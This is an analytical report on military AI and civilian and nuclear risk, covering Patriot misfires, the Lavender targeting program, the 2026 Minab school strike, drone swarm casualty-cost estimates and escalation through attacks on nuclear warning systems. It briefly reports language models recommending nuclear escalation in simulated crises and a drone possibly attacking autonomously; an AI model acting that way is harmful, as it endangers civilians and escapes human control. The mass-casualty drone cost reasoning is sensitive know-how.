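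John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot crews for the US Army for decades, discussed these failures in *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 paper for the Center for a New American Security. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then suddenly judging whether it has made a mistake. Hawley argued that crews needed to know in depth how the system could fail, while the Army had mostly taught them routines. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles in the whole war, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. A fault that would have seemed rare per hour of operation was common among the times the system fired.

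Israel's Lavender program scored people in Gaza for signs of membership in armed groups. Israeli officers told *+972* in 2024 that the army approved its wide use after a check of a few hundred names found that it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it reportedly marked at one stage would have been marked in error. The number of people wrongly killed could be lower, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, or higher, because strikes also killed relatives and neighbours. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025, but nobody has shown how many of them died because of Lavender.

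One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man. The length of the list did not require this haste, since 100 analysts could spend an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finish in about nine weeks. The Israeli military disputes this account and says that analysts must verify each target independently. The officers' testimony is detailed, but they spoke anonymously, and no outsider has audited the program.

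In Ukraine, AI software usually takes over a drone after the pilot has marked a target on the screen, and guides it for the last few hundred metres. The software could mistakenly switch to a similar object nearby. If jamming has cut the radio link, the pilot can't stop the attack even if a soldier surrenders or a civilian approaches. How often these failures happen is unknown, and investigators who find a wrecked drone would struggle to tell whether a pilot or a program was steering it just before impact.

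UN human rights monitors counted 395 civilian deaths from short-range drones in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025. Most such drones have a human pilot watching through a camera, and a UN commission found that Russian pilots had deliberately attacked civilians around Kherson. The deaths in those attacks were not AI errors, and more accurate guidance would have made the attacks deadlier. There is even less evidence on weapons that pick their own targets. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2021 UN report suggesting that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had autonomously attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya, but the report did not establish that the drone had killed anyone.

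### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the total at 168. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by October. But a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces had probably carried out the strike, and officials confirmed this to several news organisations.

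The role of old data is also well supported. The site was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground were later added, and satellite images showed changes going back almost a decade. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes how an intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of these changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guards facility.

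American forces used AI in the campaign. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Palantir's Maven Smart System, built to combine intelligence and help plan strikes, identified priority targets and helped choose weapons. The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack. This does not prove that AI had a part in the decision to hit this school.

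The claim that it did comes mainly from officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their account that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They were also short of time, because the Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault that hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Cuts had left fewer staff working to protect civilians. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a claim by CNN's sources that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

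If the officials are right, this was an unusual form of automation bias. Staff at Central Command took the absence of an alarm as a sign that their information was current, whereas the Patriot crews had believed a false alarm. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven had not been doing the check that staff expected, though Palantir may have added the tools as a precaution.

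Albergotti (2026) gave a different account in March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that analysts had compiled over many years, whereas the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. By this account, people missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and AI might have caught the mistake.

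EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats a stronger claim from Bloomberg, that Maven recommended the school site as a target. This may be compatible with Albergotti's account, because a program that ranks an existing list could recommend a site that people had put on the list long before. Early reports that a chatbot such as Claude played a decisive part in choosing the school appear unfounded, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

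The available evidence therefore suggests that stale data was the main cause. AI probably helped the military attack faster than people could check their information, and it may have falsely reassured them. No published evidence shows that AI chose the school on its own. A UN-backed mission also examined a strike that killed 22 civilians in the city of Lamerd on the same day. Its reported findings on that strike concern missiles that scattered metal pellets over a residential area, and do not mention AI. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

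### Does AI make strikes more precise?

Defenders of military AI argue that it should be compared with the people and weapons it replaces, which also make terrible mistakes. In August 2021, American analysts watched a white car in Kabul by drone for hours and wrongly concluded that its driver was preparing a bombing. The resulting strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Albergotti compares AI targeting with self-driving cars, which have caused some horrific accidents but, he says, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. At Minab, even a scan of Iranian business listings would have shown the school.

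This is a good argument for using AI to check targets that people have chosen, but a weaker one for using it to produce more targets. To check a target, the software needs only to find a reason for doubt, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. The same headquarters could use AI for both, and the effect on civilians would depend on which use grew faster.

"Precise" can mean that a weapon hits its aiming point or that the aiming point is a legitimate target. AI guidance mostly helps weapons hit their aiming points. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful drone attacks in Ukraine from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Against tanks at the front, that means fewer wasted drones and probably less stray fire. At Minab the weapon's accuracy did not help, because the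 school was the intended point of impact. The UN-backed mission reached that conclusion, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, but the US government rejects the mission's findings.

The testimony about Gaza further weakens the link between AI and restraint. Officers told *+972* that in the early weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that it often used unguided bombs because it considered guided ones too expensive for such targets. If they are right, Lavender could still have contributed to thousands of civilian deaths without making any errors, because commanders had decided in advance to accept those deaths.

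Missile defence is the best evidence for automation. Guns and interceptors that react faster than people have protected ships and cities for decades. Even Patriot's record in 2003 includes nine engagements with Iraqi missiles that might otherwise have killed soldiers or civilians. These systems usually fire at objects with nobody inside, whereas the target of an air strike may be a person whom software has wrongly identified as a militant.

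The defenders also say that forces can find and correct errors between strikes. They sometimes do, as Palantir's new tools show, and engineers can update every copy of a program at once, which nobody can do with thousands of analysts. But the record is discouraging. The first Patriot shooting did not prevent the second, ten days later. At Minab, an analyst had reportedly noticed the changes about seven years before the strike. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces were responsible, yet officials planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November elections. An earlier release could have given other units and allies that used similar software months to learn from it.

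A force can correct only the errors it recognises. It will soon hear about a destroyed school, but if software wrongly marks a man as a militant and the force kills him, it may record the strike as a success. The feedback would then make the software look more accurate than it is. To check its accuracy independently, investigators would have to examine a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody had complained about.

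No military appears to have published a comparison of civilian deaths with and without AI in similar operations. The comparison would have to count both deaths per strike and the number of strikes. Until such a study exists, it is reasonable to believe that AI could reduce civilian deaths, but not that it has done so overall.

### Could autonomous weapons kill a million people?

The harm from an error in an individual strike is limited, because an accident can use only weapons already armed and within reach. A deliberate attack with a very large swarm could be much worse. Maas and colleagues asked whether such an attack could become a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths in several regions within a few years. Other researchers had suggested thresholds between 10,000 and 10 million deaths.

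Their cost figures come from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons. He imagined small drones that cost $100 each and kill one person in half of their attacks. He then doubled the price to cover delivery:

cost = deaths × price per drone × 2 ÷ success rate

For 100,000 deaths, this gives 100,000 × $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5, or $40 million. At the same rate, a million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million. Maas and colleagues compared the $40 million with estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb, excluding the aircraft to carry it, and $18–53 million for a North Korean warhead. They concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so. Drones are also easier to acquire because they need no uranium or plutonium.

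Production seemed a greater obstacle to building a swarm large enough to cause a global catastrophe. In 2019, the defence publisher Janes had forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Consumers were buying about five million drones a year, so such a swarm might have required a large share of the civilian industry's output. Maas and colleagues acknowledged that determined states could expand production, and noted that the US Navy was already discussing defences against swarms of a million drones. They still judged a global catastrophe unlikely in the near term.

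The war in Ukraine has made the production argument out of date. Ukraine alone made roughly four million drones in 2025, or 2,000 about every four and a half hours, and its officials planned to make about seven million in 2026. Russia also makes millions. The Janes forecast was reasonable for the larger military aircraft it counted, but it was a poor guide to how many small armed drones a country at war could make.

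The same war suggests that Aguirre's cost per death was far too low. Correll's figures imply that drones have caused about 700,000 Russian casualties. The estimate below assumes that a quarter of those people died and that Ukraine used about five million drones at $500 each. These assumptions are rough, and the result could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

| | Aguirre's assumptions | Estimate from the war in Ukraine |
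|---|---|---|
| Price per drone | $100, doubled for delivery | $500 |
| Deaths per drone | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| Drones needed for a million deaths | 2 million | About 29 million |
| Cost of a million deaths | $400 million | About $14 billion |

Civilians in a city would be easier to kill than soldiers who dig in, jam radio signals and shoot back. But most of Ukraine's drones had human pilots, and nobody has shown that an autonomous swarm could find and recognise its victims across a large city. Even the higher figure is about four years of Ukraine's planned production and would cost less than 2 per cent of one year's American defence spending. Neither production capacity nor money would stop a major power that wanted such a force.

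The difficulty of delivery would probably prevent an attack with millions of drones, at least for some years. Most small attack drones fly only 10 or 20 kilometres, so the attacker would have to carry them close to cities in several parts of the world without being stopped. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and damaged bombers at distant air bases, but the operation took about 18 months to prepare. A state able to deliver a swarm thousands of times larger would probably already have missiles that could do the same damage. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare whom Maas and colleagues cite, thinks a swarm could match the destruction of Hiroshima or Nagasaki but not that of most modern nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues' conclusion therefore still looks right for the near term. The war in Ukraine has weakened their argument about production but strengthened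 their point that swarms may be less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction.

Terrorists would face the same problem with fewer resources, and would find it hard to prepare such a large attack in secret. They could kill more people with fewer drones by spreading a chemical or biological agent, or by attacking a nuclear power station. The death toll would then depend mostly on the agent or the target, and the drones might not need to be autonomous.

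Maas and colleagues also mention mass repression and genocide as little-explored cases. A government that attacks its own people already controls the territory, so it would not have to get past another country's defences. Governments can commit genocide without AI. In Rwanda in 1994, killers with machetes and guns murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, but the organisers needed many thousands of people to take part. Autonomous weapons could let a much smaller group kill on that scale without having to persuade soldiers or neighbours to take part.

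## How could AI in conventional forces lead to nuclear war?

AI in conventional forces could contribute to a nuclear war even if every nuclear system worked as designed. It could speed up the fighting until leaders have too little time to judge what the other side intends. It could lead a force to attack a radar, satellite or network that the opponent's nuclear forces also depend on. It could also help find mobile missiles and submarines, and a state that fears losing them may disperse them, strike first or give more officers the authority to launch them. None of this has led to nuclear use. Ukraine has attacked Russian warning radars and nuclear-capable bombers, with limited help from AI, and Russia has responded with conventional weapons.

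### How faster operations could lead to misjudgement

SIPRI argued in 2025 that AI outside nuclear systems raises the risk of escalation less by removing people from decisions than by taking away the conditions they need to use their judgement. Each task of a decision-support system (describing, predicting and recommending) can mislead a commander in a different way. Suppose that two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one of them drives its missile launchers out of their base:

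1. Descriptive software combines satellite images with radio intercepts and marks the launchers on a map as "deployed for firing".
2. Predictive software compares the movement with past exercises and reports an 80 per cent chance of a launch within six hours.
3. Prescriptive software recommends destroying the launchers before they can fire.

The state may have moved its launchers only because they are easiest to bomb at a known base. The label "away from base" would have left that possibility open, but "deployed for firing" rules it out before anyone makes a prediction. The 80 per cent figure looks like a measurement, but the software was trained on exercises and has no data from a war between these two states. When a general reads the recommendation, nothing on the screen shows that the reason for moving the launchers was uncertain.

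SIPRI wrote that more data may not reveal an opponent's intentions. No software can detect a decision the enemy has not yet made, and an enemy who has made one will try to hide it. Newer models can list innocent explanations for a launcher's movement when asked. SIPRI's claim that AI could not yet exercise doubt or recognise the taboo against using nuclear weapons is therefore too strong for these models. Some language models have also recommended escalation in simulated crises, which the next section examines.

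Faster operations leave less time to correct such a misjudgement. A leader who wants to change the course of a campaign has to learn of the problem, consult advisers and send new orders. If this takes 12 hours after a strike has alarmed the other side, a force that hits 100 targets a day will hit 50 more in that time, and one that hits 1,000 a day will hit 500 more. If one target in every 1,000 matters to the opponent's nuclear forces and the attacker doesn't know it, the chance of hitting at least one of these is about 5 per cent for the slower force and about 39 per cent for the faster one. This could happen even if the software identified every target correctly.

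AI could also cause escalation by helping one side to win. SIPRI notes that a state with weaker conventional forces may use nuclear weapons to stop an offensive or to force its opponent to end the war. Pakistan has smaller conventional forces than India and has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first. If AI helped India break through Pakistan's defences in two days instead of two weeks, Pakistan's leaders would have to decide sooner whether to use nuclear weapons, and other governments would have less time to arrange a ceasefire.

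Faster fighting does not always force leaders to rush a nuclear decision. Leaders whose nuclear-armed submarines are safe can wait for days while a battle goes badly, and good software might inform them sooner and leave more time for diplomacy. SIPRI supports its argument with simulated crises and older cases of automation bias, but does not cite a real crisis in which AI shortened leaders' deliberations. The danger seems greatest when a rapid defeat also threatens the losing side's nuclear weapons.

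### Attacks on systems that nuclear forces share

The satellites that would detect a nuclear attack on the United States can also detect conventional missiles flying towards its allies. In a conventional war, Russia might attack those satellites to help its missiles get past defences in Europe. "But from our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war," says James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. He gives this example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*.

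Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, named three sources of pressure to escalate after such an attack:

- Crisis instability arises when a state fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them.
- Misinterpreted warning occurs when a state takes an attack made for conventional reasons as preparation for a nuclear one.
- The damage-limitation window is the time in which a state thinks it could still destroy some of the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy fires them. If the state expects to lose the sensors and communications it needs for this, it may act before the window closes.

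Acton later added a preface about the damage-limitation window, clarifying that he does not believe the United States could destroy Russia's or China's ability to retaliate, now or in the foreseeable future. But the United States openly plans to limit damage in this way, and political leaders in a major war might not realise how likely the attempt was to fail. They could therefore escalate to preserve an option that had little value.

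Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, uses the term "incidental attacks" for strikes meant to weaken conventional operations that incidentally damage nuclear command. He expected them to become more likely and more harmful. China, Russia and the United States were all adding attacks on command systems to their conventional war plans. The United States had also saved money after the Cold War by keeping fewer backups, so each remaining system mattered more.

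New weapons can turn a system that warns only of nuclear attack into a target in a conventional war. Of existing systems, satellites would give the best warning of hypersonic gliders. If the United States deployed conventionally armed gliders, Russia would use its early-warning satellites to watch for them, which would give American commanders a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war.

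Cyberattacks can also cause confusion, because a defender who finds an intruder in a shared network may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to read messages or to shut the network down. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* explains why states might nevertheless attack command systems early in a crisis. A limited or reversible cyberattack gives the attacker a military advantage and signals a willingness to take risks, while the public and other governments probably won't notice it.

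Acton's argument does not depend on AI, but AI could make incidental attacks more common. SIPRI thinks the risk is greatest when AI leads either side to believe that an attack on a system shared by nuclear and conventional forces will succeed. Targeting software could also recommend striking a communications centre for its conventional value because its data don't show that nuclear forces use it too. The targeting database for Minab apparently still listed a school as a military site, and errors about nuclear communications may be harder to avoid because states have much stronger reasons to hide which cables carry their nuclear orders.

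The same secrecy limits the most obvious remedy, which is to give the software a list of systems to avoid. Planners could include only the systems whose connections they knew about. Acton suggests starting by making a senior official responsible for raising these risks whenever the armed forces plan a war or buy equipment. Governments could also reduce their need for such attacks. Acton thinks that in a war over the Baltic states, the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements to arrive. Stationing a larger force in the Baltic states in peacetime would make those strikes less necessary, though Russia would certainly consider it provocative.

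Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the theory behind these fears. They call "use it or lose it" false logic, and a state that fired its threatened weapons would indeed still face retaliation from its opponent's remaining forces. They also point out that armed forces have often used weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war. Russia, for example, has recently used nuclear-capable bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. They add that dual-capable weapons may strengthen deterrence.

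Their historical evidence shows that a state can use its own dual-purpose weapons without much danger. It is less informative about attacks on the warning and command systems of a nuclear-armed opponent, because no war between major nuclear powers has involved one. American policy suggests that such an attack would be very dangerous. In 2018 the Trump administration threatened that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command or warning systems. Acton thought the threat so disproportionate that an opponent might dismiss it as bluster.

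### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Mobile launchers and submarines help a state to retaliate because they are hard for an attacker to locate. To destroy a launcher, the attacker has to find it among ordinary lorries, track it until a weapon arrives and then hit it. AI could help with every step by searching far more images than analysts can, combining them with radio intercepts, sending drones to the most likely hiding places and guiding the weapon to the launcher.

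Most of the ways a state could respond to the fear of such an attack are dangerous. If it disperses its launchers, its opponent may mistake the movement for preparation to fire. If it lets field commanders launch without further orders, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, but more people are able to start a nuclear war. If it fires first, it starts the war it feared. SIPRI expects threatened states to build more weapons in peacetime and to expand the circumstances in which they would use them, which would make it harder for opponents to know which actions would provoke a nuclear response. The state with the better software might also become more willing to attack nuclear forces.

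An illustrative calculation shows why the size of the arsenal matters. Suppose that a state has n launchers with one warhead each, and that an attacker destroys each launcher with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the state loses all of them is

P(all lost) = pⁿ

The last column of the table adds a missile defence that stops half of the surviving missiles.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Average number of survivors | Chance that all are lost | Chance that no missile gets through the defence |
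|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 2 | 12% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 61% |

Each additional launcher lowers the attacker's chance of destroying them all. If p, the chance of destroying any one launcher, is 0.9, a state with 20 launchers would keep at least one 88 per cent of the time, which should still worry an attacker. If p is 0.99, that state would probably lose all of its launchers, but a state with 100 would still keep at least one 63 per cent of the time. The threatened state does not know p, however, so its leaders might hear about their opponent's new software, raise their estimate from 0.9 to 0.99 and conclude that the risk of losing all 20 launchers had risen from 12 to 82 per cent.

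Both values of p would be extremely hard to achieve. The attacker would have to find, track and hit each launcher, and each step would need to succeed about 97 per cent of the time for p to be 0.9, or 99.7 per cent for 0.99. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led air forces flew hundreds of missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but the US Air Force's official survey later could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Sensors and software are far better now, but reaching 90 per cent would still require a very large improvement on that record.

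The assumption of independence is also doubtful, especially if the attacker relies on AI. The attacker would probably use one model to search for all the launchers, so a feature that exposed one might expose them all, and a decoy that worked once might work everywhere. Suppose each launcher has a 0.99 chance of being lost if the model suits the conditions of the war and a 0.81 chance if it does not, and the two cases are equally likely. Each launcher still has a 0.9 chance of being lost on average, but the chance of losing all 20 rises from 12 to about 42 per cent. For 100 launchers, it rises from almost nothing to about 18 per cent. A large arsenal gives much less protection if one discovery can expose the whole force, so a state needs different kinds of weapon as well as many of them.

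Submarines depend more on staying hidden than on numbers. Britain carries all its nuclear weapons on four submarines and usually has only one on patrol, with no backup at sea if an attack destroys it. If AI made it possible to track submarines reliably, Britain would be badly exposed despite its advanced technology. But water blocks most of the signals that satellites and drones rely on, and AI can't analyse signals that sensors don't detect.

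Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can also help the side hiding its forces. A state could use it to plan decoys, false radio traffic and launcher movements that confuse the attacker's software. An attacker considering a first strike needs to be nearly certain of success, so the defender may only need to create serious doubt.

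Geist's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will make nuclear forces easy to find. But leaders may still fear that their forces can be found, because a state can't easily test whether its decoys have fooled an enemy's secret program. They might trust their decoys in peacetime and lose that confidence after the first few launchers were hit.

SIPRI accepts that large, varied arsenals will probably survive in the near term, because a successful attack would have to find and destroy submarines, silos and several air bases as well as mobile launchers. It considers smaller arsenals, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, more vulnerable. China is building up its forces, and SIPRI thinks fear of advanced American conventional weapons, which are becoming more autonomous, is probably part of the reason. The buildup might make a disarming strike less plausible, but it also increases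 the number of weapons that could be used in a war.

### Missile defence

Missile defences that would fail against a full attack might work against the few missiles left after a first strike, which makes small arsenals even more vulnerable. In the table, a state with 20 launchers and p = 0.9 keeps an average of two. Adding the defence triples the chance that its retaliation fails completely, from 12 to 36 per cent. The state with 100 launchers keeps an average of ten, and the defence hardly helps the attacker.

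AI could strengthen missile defences by tracking more objects at once, separating warheads from decoys and deciding which interceptor to fire at each. It might also lead the other side to overestimate those defences. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists an opponent's missile defences among the military dangers that nuclear deterrence should neutralise, according to MEMRI's *Russian President Putin Signs 'Executive Order Approving The Basic Principles'* (2024). A state that fears such defences can respond by building more missiles, or weapons such as Poseidon that travel underwater.

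Missile defences can also make nuclear war less likely. A leader who expects interceptors to stop a single missile launched by mistake has less reason to retaliate at once, and interceptors around missile bases could make a disarming strike harder. But many of these defences depend on the same radars and satellites as nuclear warning systems. An opponent who attacks those sensors to get conventional missiles through could also damage the system that would detect a nuclear attack.

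### Which states are most exposed

A state's nuclear posture affects how dangerous a mistaken judgement would be. The table lists the features of posture that SIPRI discusses and the states it gives as examples.

| Feature | Examples | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles ready to launch on warning | Russia, United States | Very little time to correct a mistake |
| No launch-on-warning policy or capability | France | More time to correct a mistake |
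| No-first-use policy, with warheads usually kept apart from launchers | China, India | More time, because crews must first fit the warheads |
| One leader decides alone | France, Russia, United States | Fewer people can stop a bad decision |
| A group may have to approve | China | More people can object |
| Small arsenal with few kinds of weapon | India, North Korea, Pakistan | An enemy could destroy more of it |
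| Nuclear-armed neighbours | India, Pakistan | Short missile flights, though fallout at home may discourage use |

AI in conventional forces most threatens the nuclear weapons of states with small arsenals, such as India. Russia and the United States could launch within minutes, but their arsenals are large enough to survive an attack. India has a smaller arsenal and more time to decide whether to launch. It could protect its weapons by fitting warheads to missiles in peacetime or preparing to launch on warning, but it would then have less time to catch a mistake.

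China may already be making this trade. Acton wrote in 2019 that China appeared to be considering a policy of launching under attack, though he thought it was more likely to adopt one temporarily in a crisis than to keep one in place every day. More recently, the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that the Chinese military's emphasis on quick reactions and combined sensor data weakens the requirement for two independent kinds of evidence. An American attack on a Chinese warning radar would be more dangerous under a launch-under-attack policy. China can do without the radar as long as it waits for proof of an attack, but if it relies on the radar to launch in time, losing it could create pressure to fire.

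SIPRI suggests requiring several people to approve each critical step before nuclear use. It also recommends checking information against other sources and explaining military activity through hotlines and advance notifications. A government that fears losing its weapons within minutes may not want to add approvals, so the approval requirement would be easiest to adopt where the danger is already lower. Cross-checking and hotlines avoid this problem if staff can use them without delaying the leader.

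### Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers

On 22 May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked a Russian early-warning site at Armavir, near the Black Sea. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the site's two radars. A second attack that month targeted a radar at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

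Russia relies on these radars to detect nuclear missiles, but Ukrainian officials told journalists that the radars also monitored Ukrainian forces, drones and missiles. The Armavir radar could probably detect some ballistic missiles over Crimea and a small part of southern Ukraine. According to *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (Acton, 2024), the Orsk radar was too far away to help Russia in the war. An attack on such a radar is easier to misread when there is little conventional military reason for it. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, publicly speculated that the United States might have directed the strikes.

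American officials told Ukraine they were concerned. Russia's doctrine already allowed for nuclear use after a conventional attack on its nuclear command system, but Acton thought this unlikely because it would be so disproportionate. He was more worried that Russia might make new nuclear threats or put its forces on higher alert to prevent further attacks. On 3 June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response", but no nuclear strike followed. Russia had probably lost little of its ability to detect an attack, because the warning system had some redundancy.

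Russia changed its doctrine later that year. The 2020 version listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch as one condition for possible nuclear use. On 25 September 2024, Putin said this condition would also cover a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones across the Russian border, according to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*. He approved the new text on 19 November. Under the old doctrine, a conventional attack had to threaten "the very existence of the state" to meet the conditions for nuclear use. A "critical threat" to sovereignty and territorial integrity is now enough, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

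SIPRI links the reference to drones with Russian concern about Ukrainian attacks. The radar strikes may well have contributed, but the attacks on bomber bases that it cites came in 2025, after the change. Russia was also trying to discourage the United States from letting Ukraine fire American missiles deep into Russia. The revision fits the prediction that conventional threats lead states to widen their conditions for nuclear use, but we can't tell from it how much drones influenced the change, let alone AI.

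The drones that Ukraine smuggled into Russia in lorries in June 2025 were part of Operation Spider's Web. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) found that they damaged or destroyed aircraft at four of the five bases that Ukraine had targeted. Estimates of the damage vary widely:

- Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and disabled 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers, according to the Soufan Center (2025).
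- CEPA, a Washington think tank, cited open-source estimates of at least 22 aircraft destroyed or damaged.
- CNAS's *‘Spider’s Web’ Warning* (2025) put the number at a dozen or more, including about 10 per cent of the bomber fleet.
- Russia admitted only that several aircraft had been struck, as The Independent's *Ukraine's drone attack on Russian warplanes was a serious blow* reported.

AI seems to have played a supporting part in Operation Spider's Web. Ukraine's security service said that human operators worked with AI and that drones followed pre-programmed routes when they lost their signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) relays reports that the Ukrainians trained software on old aircraft in museums to find weak spots on the bombers. The drones navigated with ArduPilot,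 an open-source autopilot that hobbyists had used for years. An analysis in Lawfare describes the drones as under long-range human control and treats a fully autonomous strike as a future possibility. Smuggling the drones close to the bases probably mattered more than the software.

Russia responded with record drone and missile attacks on Ukraine, according to the Soufan Center and Harvard Gazette's *Why U.S. should be worried about Ukrainian attack on Russian warplanes* (2025), but did not use nuclear weapons. Ukraine's drones had taken off inside Russia, so they did not strictly match Putin's description of a massive attack crossing the border, but a government looking for a pretext could have found one. Outsiders might not know if Russia had quietly changed the readiness of its nuclear forces.

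The attacks have continued. Newsbeast's *Ουκρανικό χτύπημα στην καρδιά της ρωσικής στρατηγικής αεροπορίας* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones wrecked a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels air base in July 2026 and hit another there in late August. UNN's *After the SBU strike on "Engels* (2026) cites an estimate, based on Ukrainian intelligence, that about 37 Tu-95s were combat-ready after the second attack. In October Ukraine claimed to have hit a nuclear-capable Iskander launcher, according to UA.News' *In October, Ukrainian forces struck at least 30 strategic targets in Russia* (2026). In late November it said it had damaged three MiG-31s at a base for aircraft that launch Kinzhal hypersonic missiles. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine Claims Airfield Strike Damaged Five Russian Warplanes as Moscow Stays Silent* reports that Putin promised Russia would "inevitably" retaliate, but he said this at a meeting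 about attacks on energy facilities.

Russia has moved some bombers out of Ukraine's reach and concentrated them at one base. Satellite images from 11 September 2026 showed 39 Tu-95s and 11 Tu-160s at Ukrainka, in the far east, according to an analyst quoted in Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei* (2026). This makes sense as a defence against Ukrainian drones, but a more powerful enemy could quickly destroy most of the bomber fleet by attacking that base. Russia evidently feared losing aircraft to Ukraine more than it feared a sudden American attack there.

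These attacks are good evidence that Russia will tolerate considerable damage to its nuclear-capable forces without using nuclear weapons. They also suggest that AI has added little to the danger so far, since human pilots and ordinary autopilots could have done most of the damage.

Strikes like Ukraine's on the Armavir radar would be much more dangerous in a war between nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not follow the strike with a nuclear attack, and Russia could still retaliate with its land-based missiles and submarines. Months passed between the largest attacks, which gave Russian leaders time to investigate each one. They would have much more reason to fear an American strike on the same radar in the first hours of a war. Even attacks that carry a serious risk can happen several times without leading to nuclear use. If each of ten attacks had a 1-in-50 chance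 of leading to it, there would still be about an 82 per cent chance that none of them did.

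## What do experiments show about people and language models in a crisis?

People sometimes give up a correct judgement because a machine disagrees, though training may make this less common. In one experiment, American military cadets followed wrong advice from an AI about half as often as civilians of a similar age. Language models often choose nuclear weapons in simulated crises, but the rules of these simulations tend to reward escalation. There is much less evidence about people receiving a model's recommendation under pressure, which is the situation that matters most for decision support.

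### How often people follow wrong advice

To measure automation bias, researchers need a task with a right answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

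Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. An extensively tested human analyst was the most persuasive adviser, but when the adviser was still in testing, participants were more likely to listen to the AI than to the human.

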